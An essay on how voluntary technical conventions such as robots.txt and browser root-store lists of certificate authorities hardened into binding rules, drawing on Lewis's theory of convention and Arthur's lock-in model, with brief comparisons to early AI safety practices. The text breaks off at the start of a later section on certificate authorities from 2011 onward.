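# How Voluntary Technical Conventions Became Internet Rules, and What That Suggests for Early AI Safety Practices

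## What a voluntary convention is and how one becomes binding

Many of the rules that govern the internet began as voluntary technical conventions. Engineers proposed a shared way of doing something, and other people adopted it without any law or contract requiring them to. Some of these conventions have since become very hard to refuse. Website owners have used the file robots.txt since 1994 to list the pages that crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) should leave alone. Certificate authorities (CAs) are organisations that use digital signatures to vouch that a cryptographic key belongs to a given website, and browser makers decide which CAs to trust. Technology companies find forbidden material by sharing databases of perceptual hashes, short codes that are similar for near-copies of the same image or video. When a page with advertising loads, an ad exchange may send possible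 buyers a bid request, a message in a common format that describes the ad slot and the person about to see it. Two privacy signals for web browsers, P3P and Do Not Track, also began as voluntary conventions but failed.

Companies that build AI systems have adopted safety practices that look rather like these conventions did early on. Developers publish model cards and system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities, tests and faults in a roughly standard format. Several have a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Compute thresholds are amounts of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. Outside testers and auditors examine some models and some companies' procedures. Whether such practices become binding depends on how habits turn into obligations, and philosophers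 and economists had worked out much of that process before the web existed.

### Conventions, standards and laws

In Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off every local call without warning after three minutes. To reconnect, one person had to redial while the other waited, and it became the habit for the original caller to ring back. The habit lasted about a decade, until the cut-offs ended. The philosopher David Lewis, whose hometown was Oberlin, used it in *Convention* (1969) to illustrate his account of convention, which most later writers take as their starting point.

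In Lewis's first, rough definition, a regularity in people's behaviour is a convention if, whenever a certain situation recurs, everyone conforms, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone prefers to conform provided the others do. In Oberlin, the person at the other end could have redialled, or the older of the two, and it would have worked almost as well as long as both expected the same thing. Each call that came back strengthened the expectation for the next. A convention doesn't need an explicit agreement, and it can continue after people forget the agreement that started it. Lewis imagines four campers who agree which direction each will search for firewood. Years later they have forgotten the agreement, and one of them is a newcomer who never heard of it, but each still searches in a separate direction because he knows he will have the ground to himself.

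Lewis also counts driving on the right in the United States as a convention, although the highway patrol punishes people who drive on the left. He reasons that if everyone else moved to the left, he would too, regardless of the patrol. His usage is reasonable in philosophy, but it puts voluntary habits and obligations under one word, so a narrower sense works better for tracing how one becomes the other. In this sense, a *convention* is a shared way of doing something that each party follows because it expects the others to, with no law or contract requiring it.

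A *de facto standard* is a specification that most of a market follows, whether or not any standards body has approved it. The QWERTY keyboard became one. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, by the economic historian Paul David (1985), traces the layout to an inventor's attempts, between 1867 and 1873, to stop the bars of an early typewriter from jamming. Other designs soon avoided the jamming problem, but between 1895 and 1905 their makers began to offer QWERTY because typists already knew it.

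A *formal standard* is a document that a recognised body has approved by a set procedure. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) issues standards for the internet's basic workings, such as the Internet Protocol, the format in which phones and laptops address and send data online. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) issues them for the web, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for many products and processes. "Formal" refers only to the procedure and does not mean that the standard is binding. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) says that calling something a standard implies no attempt by the IETF to mandate or police its use, only that people who claim to follow it should do as it describes. The IETF decides by "rough consensus and running code", meaning its participants' engineering judgement and experience with working software.

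A *legal rule* is one that a state enforces, such as the American rule to keep right. For products, the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* uses "technical regulation" for rules that are mandatory and "standard" for those that are voluntary. According to the WTO's *Technical barriers to trade*, WTO rules strongly encourage governments to base their measures on international standards, so a committee's voluntary text can become a country's law.

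*Hardening* is the process by which a voluntary convention becomes difficult to ignore, difficult to change, or legally binding. Any of these can happen without the others. QWERTY became very difficult to change though no law required it, and a legislature can write into law a practice that hardly anyone follows.

### Why following pays more as others join

Where railways with different gauges (the distance between the rails) meet, someone has to move the freight or switch equipment. Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, gave the example of Sydney and Melbourne, which are in Australian states whose gauges differed until shortly before he wrote. A railway that adopts its neighbours' gauge avoids this work for itself and for them, and makes that gauge slightly more useful to the next railway that has to choose. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption.

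The economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modeled competition between technologies that become more valuable as more people adopt them. Suppose two file formats, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order and each choose one format permanently. Half the users value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter of a format adds 0.5 to its value for the next user.

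Write n_A and n_B for the numbers who have already chosen each format. A user who prefers B gets 10 + 0.5 n_B from choosing B and 8 + 0.5 n_A from choosing A. That user will pick A, against their own taste, when

8 + 0.5 n_A > 10 + 0.5 n_B, or in other words n_A − n_B > 4.

| Already using A | Already using B | Value of A to a user who prefers B | Value of B to the same user | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
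| 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 | B |
| 6 | 4 | 11 | 12 | B |
| 8 | 4 | 12 | 12 | tie |
| 9 | 4 | 12.5 | 12 | A |
| 20 | 4 | 18 | 12 | A |

Once A leads by more than four, both kinds of user choose it. Each arrival then lengthens the lead, and B never gets another user. The same is true for A if B leads by more than four. Early on, the lead rises and falls depending on who happens to arrive, but sooner or later it passes four in one direction. From a level start this takes about twenty users on average, if a coin toss settles ties. In general, the critical lead equals the gap in taste divided by the gain per adopter, here 2 / 0.5, according to *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*. If each adopter adds only 0.1, as in the version of Arthur's table that Puffert reproduces in *Path Dependence*, the lead has to pass twenty.

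The order in which users arrive can matter more than their preferences. Suppose five users prefer format A and five prefer format B. If the two groups arrive alternately, each format ends up with five users. If the five who prefer A arrive first, A already has a five-user lead when the others arrive, so all ten use A.

*Path dependence* means that present options depend on earlier choices, even when the reasons for those choices are gone. Puffert's main example is the railway gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. The engineer George Stephenson knew it from coal tramways near Newcastle and used it for the first modern railways. Most engineers since then have favoured a broader gauge, but over half the world's railway routes now use Stephenson's. None of the original track survives. The gauge persists because of the *installed base*, the systems, files and contracts that are already built around a convention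 and would have to change if it did. Rails and wheels wear out, but never all at once, so a railway replaces each worn part with another of the same gauge.

*Lock-in* is a state in which a better alternative exists, but each party would lose more than it gained by switching alone. Economists dispute how often markets really lock in to something inferior. In Arthur's model, the bonus needed to win users back to B rises quickly as A's lead grows. When A leads by five users, a bonus of slightly more than half a point on B is enough to win back the next user who prefers B. After another hundred users have chosen A, the bonus has to exceed fifty points. Arthur therefore concludes that ordinary taxes and subsidies do little once a market has settled.

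David's history of the keyboard adds a point missing from the arithmetic, that one side of a market may find it much easier to change than the other. By the 1890s a typewriter maker could cheaply put a different layout on a machine, but a typist could not easily learn a new one. So makers changed their machines to suit the typists, and a layout that had existed on perhaps 5,000 American machines at the start of the 1880s became the industry standard.

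### What the model leaves out

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the first version of the paper, Arthur (1983) deliberately simplified by assuming that nobody owns or prices either technology, that users cannot wait, and that they care only about how many people have already adopted each one. He pointed out that the last assumption fits standards badly, because people who choose a standard also consider what others will choose later. A widespread expectation that technology A will win can be enough to make it win.

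For the internet, the more serious omissions are sanctions, gatekeepers and law. A *gatekeeper* is a party that can shut others out of something they need if they do not follow the convention. Suppose the maker of the most popular browser refuses to open files in format B, which lowers B's value to its users by three points. B is now worth 7 to the people who like it best, and A is worth 8 to them, so everybody picks A from the first arrival onwards and luck plays no part. A fine of the same size would have the same effect. Timing matters a great deal, though. If A is already more than ten users ahead, a three-point penalty on A drives nobody to B. That would take a much harsher penalty, which a gatekeeper may well be able to impose. A refusal that lowers A's value by fifty points can overturn a lead of ninety users.

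The model also assumes that whoever follows a convention gains by following it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes similar objections to Lewis. Margaret Gilbert and Andrei Marmor say he leaves out the sense that people *ought* to conform, and others stress the reproach that follows when they don't. Lewis had already argued that conventions tend to become norms, because people come to expect one another to conform and to punish those who don't, but Gilbert answers that a tendency is not enough.

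Robert Sugden's objection is more useful for technical conventions. He describes two academics who exchange houses for their sabbaticals. Each would find it easier to leave the other's house in a mess, but if they have a standing arrangement, each takes care because the other can retaliate next time. Oberlin's callers needed no such threat, since anyone who broke the habit failed to reconnect. Several internet conventions, and most AI safety practices, are closer to the house exchange. A crawler's operator gives up pages it could have fetched, and an AI developer pays for tests and then publishes the faults they reveal. When following a convention means giving something up for somebody else's benefit, having many followers may not be enough to keep it going.

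### Four questions to ask of a convention

Ignoring a convention may lead to nothing worse than a call that fails to reconnect, or it may lead to a gatekeeper's refusal or a fine. It also matters who bears the consequences. When a crawler ignores a site's robots.txt, the site bears them, at least at first.

Who can change a convention depends on how firms came to share it. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists four ways firms make their products work together: they can adopt the same design separately, negotiate in a standards body, follow a leader, or use converters between rival designs. No single typist or typewriter maker could have replaced QWERTY. The IETF can publish a new version of a protocol but cannot make anyone install it, whereas a dominant firm may be able to change a convention by itself.

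Conventions differ in who can check compliance. Anyone can see a driver on the wrong side of the road, but a company that says it tested a product in a certain way may be the only one able to tell whether it did. Others then have to rely on the company's word unless someone outside it gets access.

*Does a court or a law rely on it?* A statute may copy a convention or refer to it by name, and a judge may treat it as evidence of what a careful company does. A change to a technical document can then alter people's legal duties, even if they had no say in writing it. How much the law adds depends on the convention. Lewis thought the highway patrol's punishments unnecessary, since no driver wants to meet oncoming traffic. But an outside penalty could decide whether the house exchange, or a practice like it, survives.

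## robots.txt from 1994 to 2022: a request that major crawlers chose to honour

In July 1993 Steve Putz of Xerox PARC, a research laboratory in California, wanted to separate people from programs in his web server's statistics. In *WWW robots should be identified* (Putz, 1993) he asked anyone running a robot, as people then called crawlers, to announce its network address on www-talk, a mailing list for the web's developers. This was a sensible request while the web was still small. Martijn Koster, a software engineer at the British company Nexor, began his *Guidelines for Robot Writers* (1993) by asking readers whether they really needed a robot.

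Koster proposed robots.txt because some robots requested pages faster than a server could supply them or fetched the same files repeatedly. Others got stuck following links through an endless series of pages that a script generated on demand. Some triggered scripts that had side effects, such as recording votes. *Robots in the Web* (Koster, 1995) describes a simulation of 20 simultaneous downloads from his own server, which became very slow within minutes. In the week he wrote the paper, a real robot crashed the server with 170 requests in a row.

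### A proposal to people he already knew

On 25 February 1994, Koster posted *Important: Spiders, Robots and Web Wanderers* to the www-talk mailing list. He had set up a page with a code of practice, a list of all known robots, and a proposed standard for server owners to indicate which parts of a site robots should avoid. He asked people not to argue about whether robots were good or bad. The standard needed no change to servers, browsers or protocols, and he foresaw no fundamental problems because "the major robot writers are in favour of this idea".

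Robot authors worked out the details on a separate mailing list, where they also shortened the file's name from RobotsNotWanted.txt to robots.txt (Pierce, 2024, *The text file that runs the internet*). By 30 June most of them had agreed on a text. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) describes the standard as "not enforced by anybody" and offers no guarantee that every robot will use it. Three days later, in *ANNOUNCE: A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), Koster told www-talk that most robots in operation already followed it or would soon.

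The process took about four months. Adoption could have been slow, because a robots.txt file is of little use until crawlers read it. Koster avoided this by first approaching robot authors, a smaller group than website owners. He had a list of them, and each could comply by adding one request per site. Website owners didn't have to agree to anything, since a site without the file stayed as open as before.

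Robot authors also faced criticism from their peers on the mailing lists. In October 1994 Nick Arnett warned that his indexing program would hit a conference's server "fairly hard". Roy Fielding (1994) called this "just plain irresponsible", and Daniel Connolly (1994) joined in under the subject line *No Nasty Robots!* The following spring, Koster wrote that there was "considerable public pressure" on robots to comply, and he thought his public list of active robots added to it. But Darren New (1995) reminded www-talk that some robots would never fetch robots.txt.

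### How a crawler reads the file

The site owner puts a plain text file at the top level of the site, for example at https://www.example.com/robots.txt, and a well-behaved crawler requests it before anything else. The file is made up of groups, each starting with one or more User-agent lines that name crawlers. The Disallow and Allow lines below them apply to those crawlers. An asterisk in the User-agent line covers every crawler that has no group of its own.

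```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/2020/
Disallow: /*.pdf$

User-agent: MapBot
Disallow: /drafts/
```

If a crawler named NewsBot reads this file, it finds no group with its name and uses the asterisk group. It compares the path of each page it might fetch with the paths in that group, starting from the first character. If several rules match, it follows the one with the longest path. If an Allow rule and a Disallow rule have equally long paths, it follows the Allow rule, and if no rule matches, it may fetch the page. In a rule's path, an asterisk stands for any run of characters and a dollar sign for the end of the address.

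| Crawler | Page | Matching rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsBot | /about.html | none | may fetch |
| NewsBot | /archive/1998/may.html | Disallow: /archive/ | stays out |
| NewsBot | /archive/2020/may.html | Disallow: /archive/ (9 characters); Allow: /archive/2020/ (14 characters) | may fetch |
| NewsBot | /reports/budget.pdf | Disallow: /*.pdf$ | stays out |
| MapBot | /archive/1998/may.html | none in its own group | may fetch |
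| MapBot | /drafts/plan.html | Disallow: /drafts/ | stays out |

MapBot may enter the 1998 archive because a crawler with its own group ignores the asterisk group. An owner who wants to keep MapBot out too has to repeat the rule in MapBot's group.

The IETF published the rules in this form in 2022. The 1994 text had only User-agent and Disallow, and a Disallow path covered every address that began with it. A crawler built strictly to that text could obey this file in good faith and still behave differently from one built to the 2022 rules. It would skip the Allow line as unrecognised and stay out of the 2020 archive. It would also treat the PDF rule as a literal path, which matches no page on the site, and download the budget.

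A robots.txt file cannot block a crawler. A crawler chooses its own name, and the protocol gives the server no way to check it. A program that gives a false name, or never asks for the file, receives the pages as usual. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022) states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". It also warns that anyone can read the file, so an owner who lists a private folder there reveals its location. An owner who wants to keep people out needs a password or something similar.

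Owners cannot use the file to control what happens to a page after a crawler fetches it, either. Koster noticed in *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion* (1996) that people were using Disallow both for pages they did not want robots to fetch and for pages they only wanted left out of search indexes. He recommended a separate tag inside the page for the second purpose, and search engines came to support one, "noindex". Rijo reports in *Explaining robots.txt* (2026) that a search engine can list a page it has never fetched, because other sites link to it. A crawler that obeys Disallow never finds the tag, so an owner who wants a page out of the search results has to let the crawler fetch it.

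### Why search engines complied

Crawlers complied partly because the file helped them. A crawler stuck in an endless chain of generated pages wastes time and server capacity, and Koster meant the file partly as a warning about such places. Search engines also depended on site owners, and each side expected to deal with the other again. Site owners gave up some bandwidth and got visitors in return, and an owner who felt badly treated could block a crawler at the server. John Mueller of Google told Pierce that the well-known search engines comply because "they don't want to annoy people". Google's *Robots Refresher* (2025) gives much the same reasons. Both accounts come from the company with the best-known crawler, but they fit the incentives.

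Croft Press' *Internet Agent Etiquette* quotes a 1997 book by Andrew Leonard, who thought the robots.txt protocol "offered little protection" once search companies were competing to have the fastest robot. He had a point, but the file had never covered speed. A crawler could respect every Disallow line and still overload the server with requests for the remaining pages.

People had already asked Koster to add lines to robots.txt that would set the pause between requests, preferred visiting hours and a limit on how often robots came back. Accepted practice in 1996 was to wait at least 30 seconds between requests, which was too fast for some sites and too slow for others. Koster opposed most extensions because each would make the file harder to write and read, and because he expected only some robots to support a new line.

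Only some crawlers support Crawl-delay, an unofficial robots.txt line that asks for a pause between requests. Bing has documented its support since 2009 and Google ignores it, according to Rijo. Sitemap, a line that points crawlers to a list of the site's pages, gained wider support after search engines began to adopt it in 2006. This may be partly because a sitemap helps a crawler find pages, while a delay slows it down.

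The core of the format hardly changed. Google's 2025 series notes that a file from the early days would still be valid. In late 1996 Koster wrote a stricter specification for the IETF, also called *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1996), but the draft expired in June 1997 and the 1994 text stayed in use. More sites adopted the format, and some made mistakes in their files. The programmer Simon Willison (2007) noted a survey of 4.6 million robots.txt files that found 69 misspellings of "disallow".

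### Courts and archivists

Blake Field, a Nevada lawyer, wrote 51 short works in three days in January 2004 and put them on a free website, with a robots.txt file that allowed every crawler. Google indexed them and, as Field expected, offered searchers "Cached" links to its own copies. He sued Google for $2,550,000. In *Field v. Google Inc* (2006), a federal court in Nevada ruled for Google on several grounds. One was that Field had given Google an implied licence, because he knew that a "no-archive" tag in his pages would have prevented the links and deliberately left it out.

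The licence therefore depended on the tag, and robots.txt was part of the background. Relying on Google's expert, Judge Jones did find that the internet industry had widely recognised the file as a standard since 1994. Two years later, in *Parker v. Yahoo*, a judge applied the reasoning to robots.txt itself. The law firm Proskauer (2008) reports that the plaintiff admitted he had chosen not to use the file, and that the court treated this as settling the question of an implied licence.

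The other much-cited ruling concerned the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that stores old copies of web pages and shows them through its Wayback Machine. At the time, if a site's owner added a robots.txt file, the Archive hid even the copies it had already made, and if the file blocked any part of the site, the Archive hid all of it. In July 2003 its servers malfunctioned, and a law firm defending a client against a company called Healthcare Advocates saw pages that the Archive should have hidden. The company sued the firm for "hacking".

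In *Healthcare Advocates, Inc. v. Harding, Earley, Follmer & Frailey* (2007), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania had to decide whether robots.txt was a technological access control that American copyright law forbids people to circumvent. Judge Kelly held that it was in this case, because the Internet Archive's software normally blocked the pages when it found the file, but he added that it would not be in every case. The law firm being sued still won, because it had only made ordinary requests, which the Archive's faulty servers had answered.

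None of these three rulings settled what a crawler's operator risks by knowingly ignoring a Disallow line. Field had invited Google to crawl his site, Parker had no robots.txt file, and Healthcare Advocates had agreed to drop its claims against the Archive before the judge ruled. In practice, the rulings affected website owners, who could lose a copyright claim if they knew about the convention and did not use it to opt out, although nobody was required to use the file.

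In 2017, Pierce recounts, the Archive itself announced that it would no longer abide by robots.txt. Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, explained that files written for search engines "do not necessarily serve our archival purposes". The complaint was reasonable, because under the old all-or-nothing policy an owner who wanted to keep one folder out of Google could hide a site's entire history. The Archive's decision also showed how easily a well-regarded organisation could stop following the convention.

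### Google takes the protocol to the IETF

On 1 July 2019 Google announced that it was working with Koster to make the protocol an internet standard. About half a billion websites relied on it by then, and Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) attributes developers' differing interpretations to the lack of an official text. Google also published the code of its parser, the program that reads the files, so that others could copy its behaviour exactly. The next day it said it would stop honouring unofficial rules from 1 September, including a "noindex" line that some site owners had been putting in robots.txt. Site owners had no vote on the change, which Google justified, Rijo reports, by saying that other rules contradicted these lines in all but 0.001% of files.

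The IETF published the *Robots Exclusion Protocol* as RFC (Request for Comments) 9309 on 9 September 2022, 28 years after robot authors had settled the practice. A draft from ten months earlier (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2021) was still labelled "Informational", but the published version was a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track. Koster's three co-authors all worked for Google.

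RFC 9309 added Allow, the wildcards and the longest-match rule to the official text. It also specified what a crawler should do if its request for robots.txt fails. If the file is unavailable and the server returns an error code in the 400s, the crawler may fetch anything. If the server itself fails and returns a code in the 500s, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits, although after a long time, for example 30 days, it may act as if there were no file. Crawlers should not rely on a saved copy for more than 24 hours, and they must read at least the first 500 kibibytes of the file, which is also Google's limit.

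RFC 9309, the 2022 standard, leaves out crawl-delay and the noindex line, and mentions Sitemap only as an example of other records that crawlers may choose to read. Although it contains capitalised MUSTs, it describes the rules as ones that crawlers "are requested to honor" and sets no penalty for those that don't. In 2024 Gary Illyes of Google, one of its co-authors, wrote in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol* that the system still relied on honour, and that for badly behaved crawlers "we will always have firewalls". The standard also gives site owners no way to state what a crawler's operator may do with their pages. Many owners wanted this within a year, when AI companies began to offer them ways to opt out of training.

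## Certificate authorities from 1994 to 2012: how browser makers' lists became an admission rule

When a website's certificate fails the browser's check, visitors see a warning instead of the site, whereas a crawler that ignores robots.txt still gets the page. This makes browser makers gatekeepers for every certificate authority (CA) that sells certificates to the public, although no government gave them the role. The role began with a short list of CAs that Netscape, an early browser company, built into its software in 1994.

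### How a browser checks a certificate

When a customer types a card number into a shop's website, the browser encrypts it using a key pair. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it (Mueller 2026, *The Emergence of Public Key Infrastructures*). The weak point is how the browser gets the public key. Someone who controls a café's wireless network could intercept a connection to bank.example, send the browser their own public key, and read everything before passing it on to the real bank.

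A certificate is a small file that prevents this by tying a public key to a name. It works in five steps:

1. The bank generates a key pair, keeps the private key on its server and sends the public key to a CA.
2. The CA checks that the applicant controls bank.example, for example by sending an email and waiting for the right response.
3. The CA puts the name, the public key and an expiry date into a certificate and signs it with the CA's own private key.
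4. The bank's server sends this certificate to each browser that connects.
5. The browser checks the signature, the name and the date, and makes the server prove that it holds the matching private key. A thief who copies the certificate therefore gains nothing.

A CA computes its signature with arithmetic. In a toy example of the RSA method, the CA's public key is the pair (33, 3) and its private key is 7. The CA first reduces the certificate to a short number, a hash, which here is 5. It then computes 5⁷, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14, as the signature. The browser computes 14³, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the hash it computed from the certificate. If an attacker replaces the public key in the certificate, the hash changes and no longer matches, and making a new signature requires the CA's private key. Anyone who can factor 33 can work out that key,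 so real CAs use numbers with hundreds of digits.

The browser also needs the CA's public key, and it gets that from another certificate. CAs usually keep their most important key out of daily use and sign with an intermediate one, so a typical chain has three certificates:

| Certificate | Signed by | How the browser gets it |
|---|---|---|
| bank.example | Intermediate CA | The bank's server sends it |
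| Intermediate CA | Root CA | The bank's server sends it |
| Root CA | Itself | It came with the browser or operating system |

A browser accepts a root CA because it is in the root store, the list of CAs that the browser or operating system trusts. The root CA also signs its own certificate, but that signature proves nothing, since anyone can sign their own.

Any CA on a browser's list can sign a certificate for any site. Suppose a browser trusts 100 CAs, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of issuing a certificate for bank.example to someone other than the bank. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63.4%. If the bank buys its own certificate from a CA that never makes mistakes, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.99⁹⁹, or about 63.0%. The 1% is invented, but the result explains much of what followed. A website gains almost no protection by paying for a careful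 CA, so CAs have little market incentive to be careful.

### Netscape's short list

In the early 1990s many specialists expected governments to sit at the top of this hierarchy. Mueller describes a 1994 proposal for a "top-level national node" in the United States, and a March 1995 Utah law that made a state agency the root CA. Other American states and Malaysia copied the law. Netscape was already distributing a browser with its own list of trusted CAs.

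Netscape's encryption protocol, SSL, needed a CA to work, but no CA served the general public when the first test version of Netscape's browser came out. According to O'Reilly's *Certification Authority Certificates*, Netscape did not set up its own CA because other companies might have called that anticompetitive. Hickman (1994), a Netscape engineer, also cited liability. Netscape turned to RSA Data Security, which had supplied its cryptographic software and already ran a CA. Hickman wrote that the company had compiled a few "important issuer" certificates into the browser, adding, "This is all we had time for in this release".

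People objected at once. Amanda Walker complained in December 1994 that the design tied other browsers to RSA's certificates and, in most cases, to its high royalties. In April 1995 Netscape's chief scientist, Taher Elgamal, replied to another critic that the company had included some roots "for convenience" and that later versions would let users import any root they chose. But in June Netscape was still telling a customer, Jamey Maze, that only RSA could supply certificates for its servers. That September Jeff Weinstein (1995), also of Netscape, repeated the promise about users' choice, saying that Navigator 2.0 would let people add CAs and mark others as untrusted.

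Users' control over the list made little difference to the market, because no shop could ask every customer to change a browser setting before buying something. Shops therefore had reason to pay only the CAs that came with the browser. Mueller lists five roots in Navigator 2, two from RSA and one each from CommerceNet, AT&T and MCI Mail. He treats that release as the origin of today's system, though Hickman's message shows that the list was older. Around 2000, a tester found that a development version of Mozilla, the open-source successor to Netscape's browser, did not recognise a VeriSign certificate, and wrote in a bug report that shipping without reasonable roots was "practically impossible".

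RSA spun off its certificate business as VeriSign in April 1995. Cisco's *VeriSign Closes $30 Million in Private Financing From Ten Leading Companies* said that VeriSign had over 12,000 websites as customers, and Mueller reports that it had sold more than 485,000 website certificates by the end of 2000. VeriSign and its competitors needed no licensing law and set out who was liable for what in agreements that customers accepted with a click.

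Because many people still used old browsers and operating systems, CAs already on the list had an advantage. Before Windows XP, most computers received new roots only if their owners installed them by hand. A root that had shipped with an older version of Internet Explorer therefore worked on more machines than a new one, and companies bought and sold such roots. Ryan Hurst, who ran Microsoft's root program for deciding which CAs Windows would trust, remembers GoDaddy, a domain name seller, calling to ask whether any CA was for sale. He suggested his former employer ValiCert, and a few months later GoDaddy had ValiCert's roots.

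### From a cheque to an audit

Hurst's blog post *How did I get involved in PKI?* (Unmitigated Risk, 2014) describes how little a CA once had to do to get onto a browser maker's list. His managers at Microsoft told him the root program was the least important of his jobs, and he found practically no requirements, no contracts and no full list of contacts. He says Netscape's only requirement was that the CA's cheque for $250,000 cleared. In *New SSL/TLS certs to each live no longer than 47 days*, iang (2025) remembers that Opera, a smaller browser maker, charged $8,000. These are recollections, and iang is openly hostile to the industry, but both describe early entry as depending more on money or contacts than on security.

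Hurst worked with AICPA, the American accountants' institute, to finish and adopt an audit called WebTrust for CAs. Microsoft then signed a contract with every CA in its program. Each CA had to meet technical requirements and pay for an outside audit, and the contract stated when Microsoft could remove the CA from the program. The process took a full Windows release cycle. European CAs could use a parallel audit regime based on standards from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body.

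A WebTrust auditor gives an opinion on whether a CA had effective controls over a period. A published example from DigiCert (2019) covers how the CA protects keys, checks customers' information, controls access to buildings and systems, and approves intermediate CAs. The standard is "reasonable assurance". An auditor who finds good procedures can still miss a certificate that went to the wrong person, and the CA hires the auditor. Outside monitoring had already failed commercially. ValiCert, where Hurst worked before joining Microsoft, wanted to monitor CAs, but the largest CA threatened to sue and changed its terms to stop others from redistributing information about its certificates.

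The audits gave browser makers a reason to look at old entries in their lists. In 2010 Mozilla's staff found a root in Firefox with no current audit, and RSA and VeriSign each said it did not own the root. A commenter on the news site LWN pointed out that the root had come from RSA, which no longer used or maintained it. Until then, Firefox would have accepted any certificate signed with the root's key.

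Browser makers never merged their programs. *Certificate Root Stores* (Purushothaman and Abdou, 2021) compared the lists of Apple, Microsoft, Mozilla and Google and found large differences, including in which government-owned certificates they trusted. A CA that wants to sell to ordinary websites has to satisfy every major program, so in practice it faces the strictest rule on each point. Users, however, are exposed to every CA that their own software trusts, including those that other programs rejected.

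### The CA/Browser Forum and the green bar

Audits tested whether a CA followed its procedures, but each CA still wrote its own. One company used Class 1 for certificates that required meeting the customer in person, while another called them Class 3. Hurst brought the CAs together in Washington to agree on common practices. A new CA that sold only cheap, lightly checked certificates complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that the meeting was anticompetitive, and the Justice Department questioned Hurst under oath. Hurst understood that the government found the complaint baseless, but Microsoft's lawyers told him to stop.

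About a year and a half later the CAs organised themselves, holding their first official meeting on 17 May 2005 in New York, according to *It all happened 10 years ago* (Roylance, 2015). Phillip Hallam-Baker, who worked at VeriSign and helped to call the meeting, explains why in *The actual history of EV* (2019). VeriSign's original certificates required a company to show that it legally existed, so a fraudulent shop would have to register a new company each time it was caught. Cheaper competitors checked only that the buyer controlled the domain name, so a fraudulent shop could get a certificate without registering a company. Hallam-Baker wanted an industry effort to stop this "race to the bottom". His boss ordered him to prevent any industry association, because one might threaten VeriSign's lead. The meeting took place in the four months after that boss left and before his successor arrived.

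The group became the CA/Browser Forum. In June 2007 it adopted its Extended Validation (EV) guidelines, under which a CA takes extra steps to verify the organisation behind a website. Browsers then marked such sites with colours or icons, most visibly a green address bar (CA/Browser Forum, 2013). Chrome and Firefox removed their EV display from the address bar in 2019.

EV gave CAs a more expensive product and gave browser makers a way to reward it, but it did not make the weakest CA any stricter. A criminal who obtained an ordinary certificate for a bank's domain could still show customers a page with no browser warning, and customers would have to notice that the green indicator was missing.

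### Requirements that the Forum cannot enforce

The CA/Browser Forum adopted minimum rules for all website certificates, the Baseline Requirements, in November 2011, and they took effect on 1 July 2012. By the time of adoption, attackers had broken into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and browser makers had removed it. The work had begun before that crisis, since the Forum called the text a "multiyear effort". The rules cover the security of the CA's own systems, key sizes, audits, liability and the cancellation of bad certificates. For the cheapest certificate, the CA must confirm that the applicant owns or controls the domain. If the certificate also names an organisation, the CA must check its name and address against a reliable source, such as a government register. The rules do not cover whether the business behind the site is honest.

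When the Forum announced the requirements in December 2011, it named 13 CAs that had committed to meet the July date. Together they had issued more than 94% of valid public certificates, according to the survey company Netcraft. The CAs that had not committed mattered more than they would have for an ordinary standard, because a browser would accept a false certificate from the smallest CA as readily as from the largest.

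The Forum could not compel anyone in that 6%, and it has no power to fine a CA or withdraw its certificates. Its *Bylaws* call it a "voluntary gathering" with "no regulatory or industry powers over its members or others". So it asked the WebTrust and ETSI bodies to write the requirements into their audits, and it asked browser and operating system makers to make them a condition of entry to root stores. A CA removed from those stores has little left to sell to public websites, and Mueller credits the browser makers' threat of removal for the rules' force.

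Tim Callan of the CA Sectigo, who attended the second meeting, says in *Root Causes 45* (2019) that following the Baseline Requirements is "necessary but not sufficient", because a browser maker can drop a CA that follows all of them. Google decided without a Forum ballot to stop trusting Symantec's certificates.

CAs and browser makers vote as separate groups. Under bylaws first adopted in 2012, a ballot needs at least two-thirds of the votes cast by CAs and a majority of those cast by browser makers, with at least one yes in each group. Abstentions count only towards the quorum, which is more than half of the active members. *Ballot 206*, on working groups, and a later clean-up of the rules, recorded in *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC095v3*, both passed unanimously, but their turnouts show how differently votes count in the two groups.

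| Ballot | CAs voting | CA "no" votes needed to block | Browser makers voting | Browser "no" votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 206 (2018) | 16 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| SC095v3 | 24 | 9 | 2 | 1 |

With only Apple and Mozilla voting on the browser side, a refusal from either would have defeated the ballot even with 24 CAs in favor. CAs can also block a ballot if enough of them vote against it, so neither side can write the common text alone. Both sides still benefit from the vote, because CAs would rather follow one rulebook than four and browser makers get advice from the companies that have to carry out the rules. After Hurst's experience, a public ballot was probably also legally safer than a private agreement. The bylaws require members to open every face-to-face meeting with an antitrust statement that rules out discussion of prices and customers.

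Even when CAs veto a ballot, a browser maker can still act alone. In 2019 Google proposed a ballot to shorten the maximum lifetime of certificates. Every browser maker that voted supported it, but about 70% of the voting CAs opposed it, and it failed. In October of that year, Callan pointed out that browser makers could program their software to reject certificates with longer lifetimes.

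## Certificate authorities from 2011 to 2026: removals, public logs and shorter certificates

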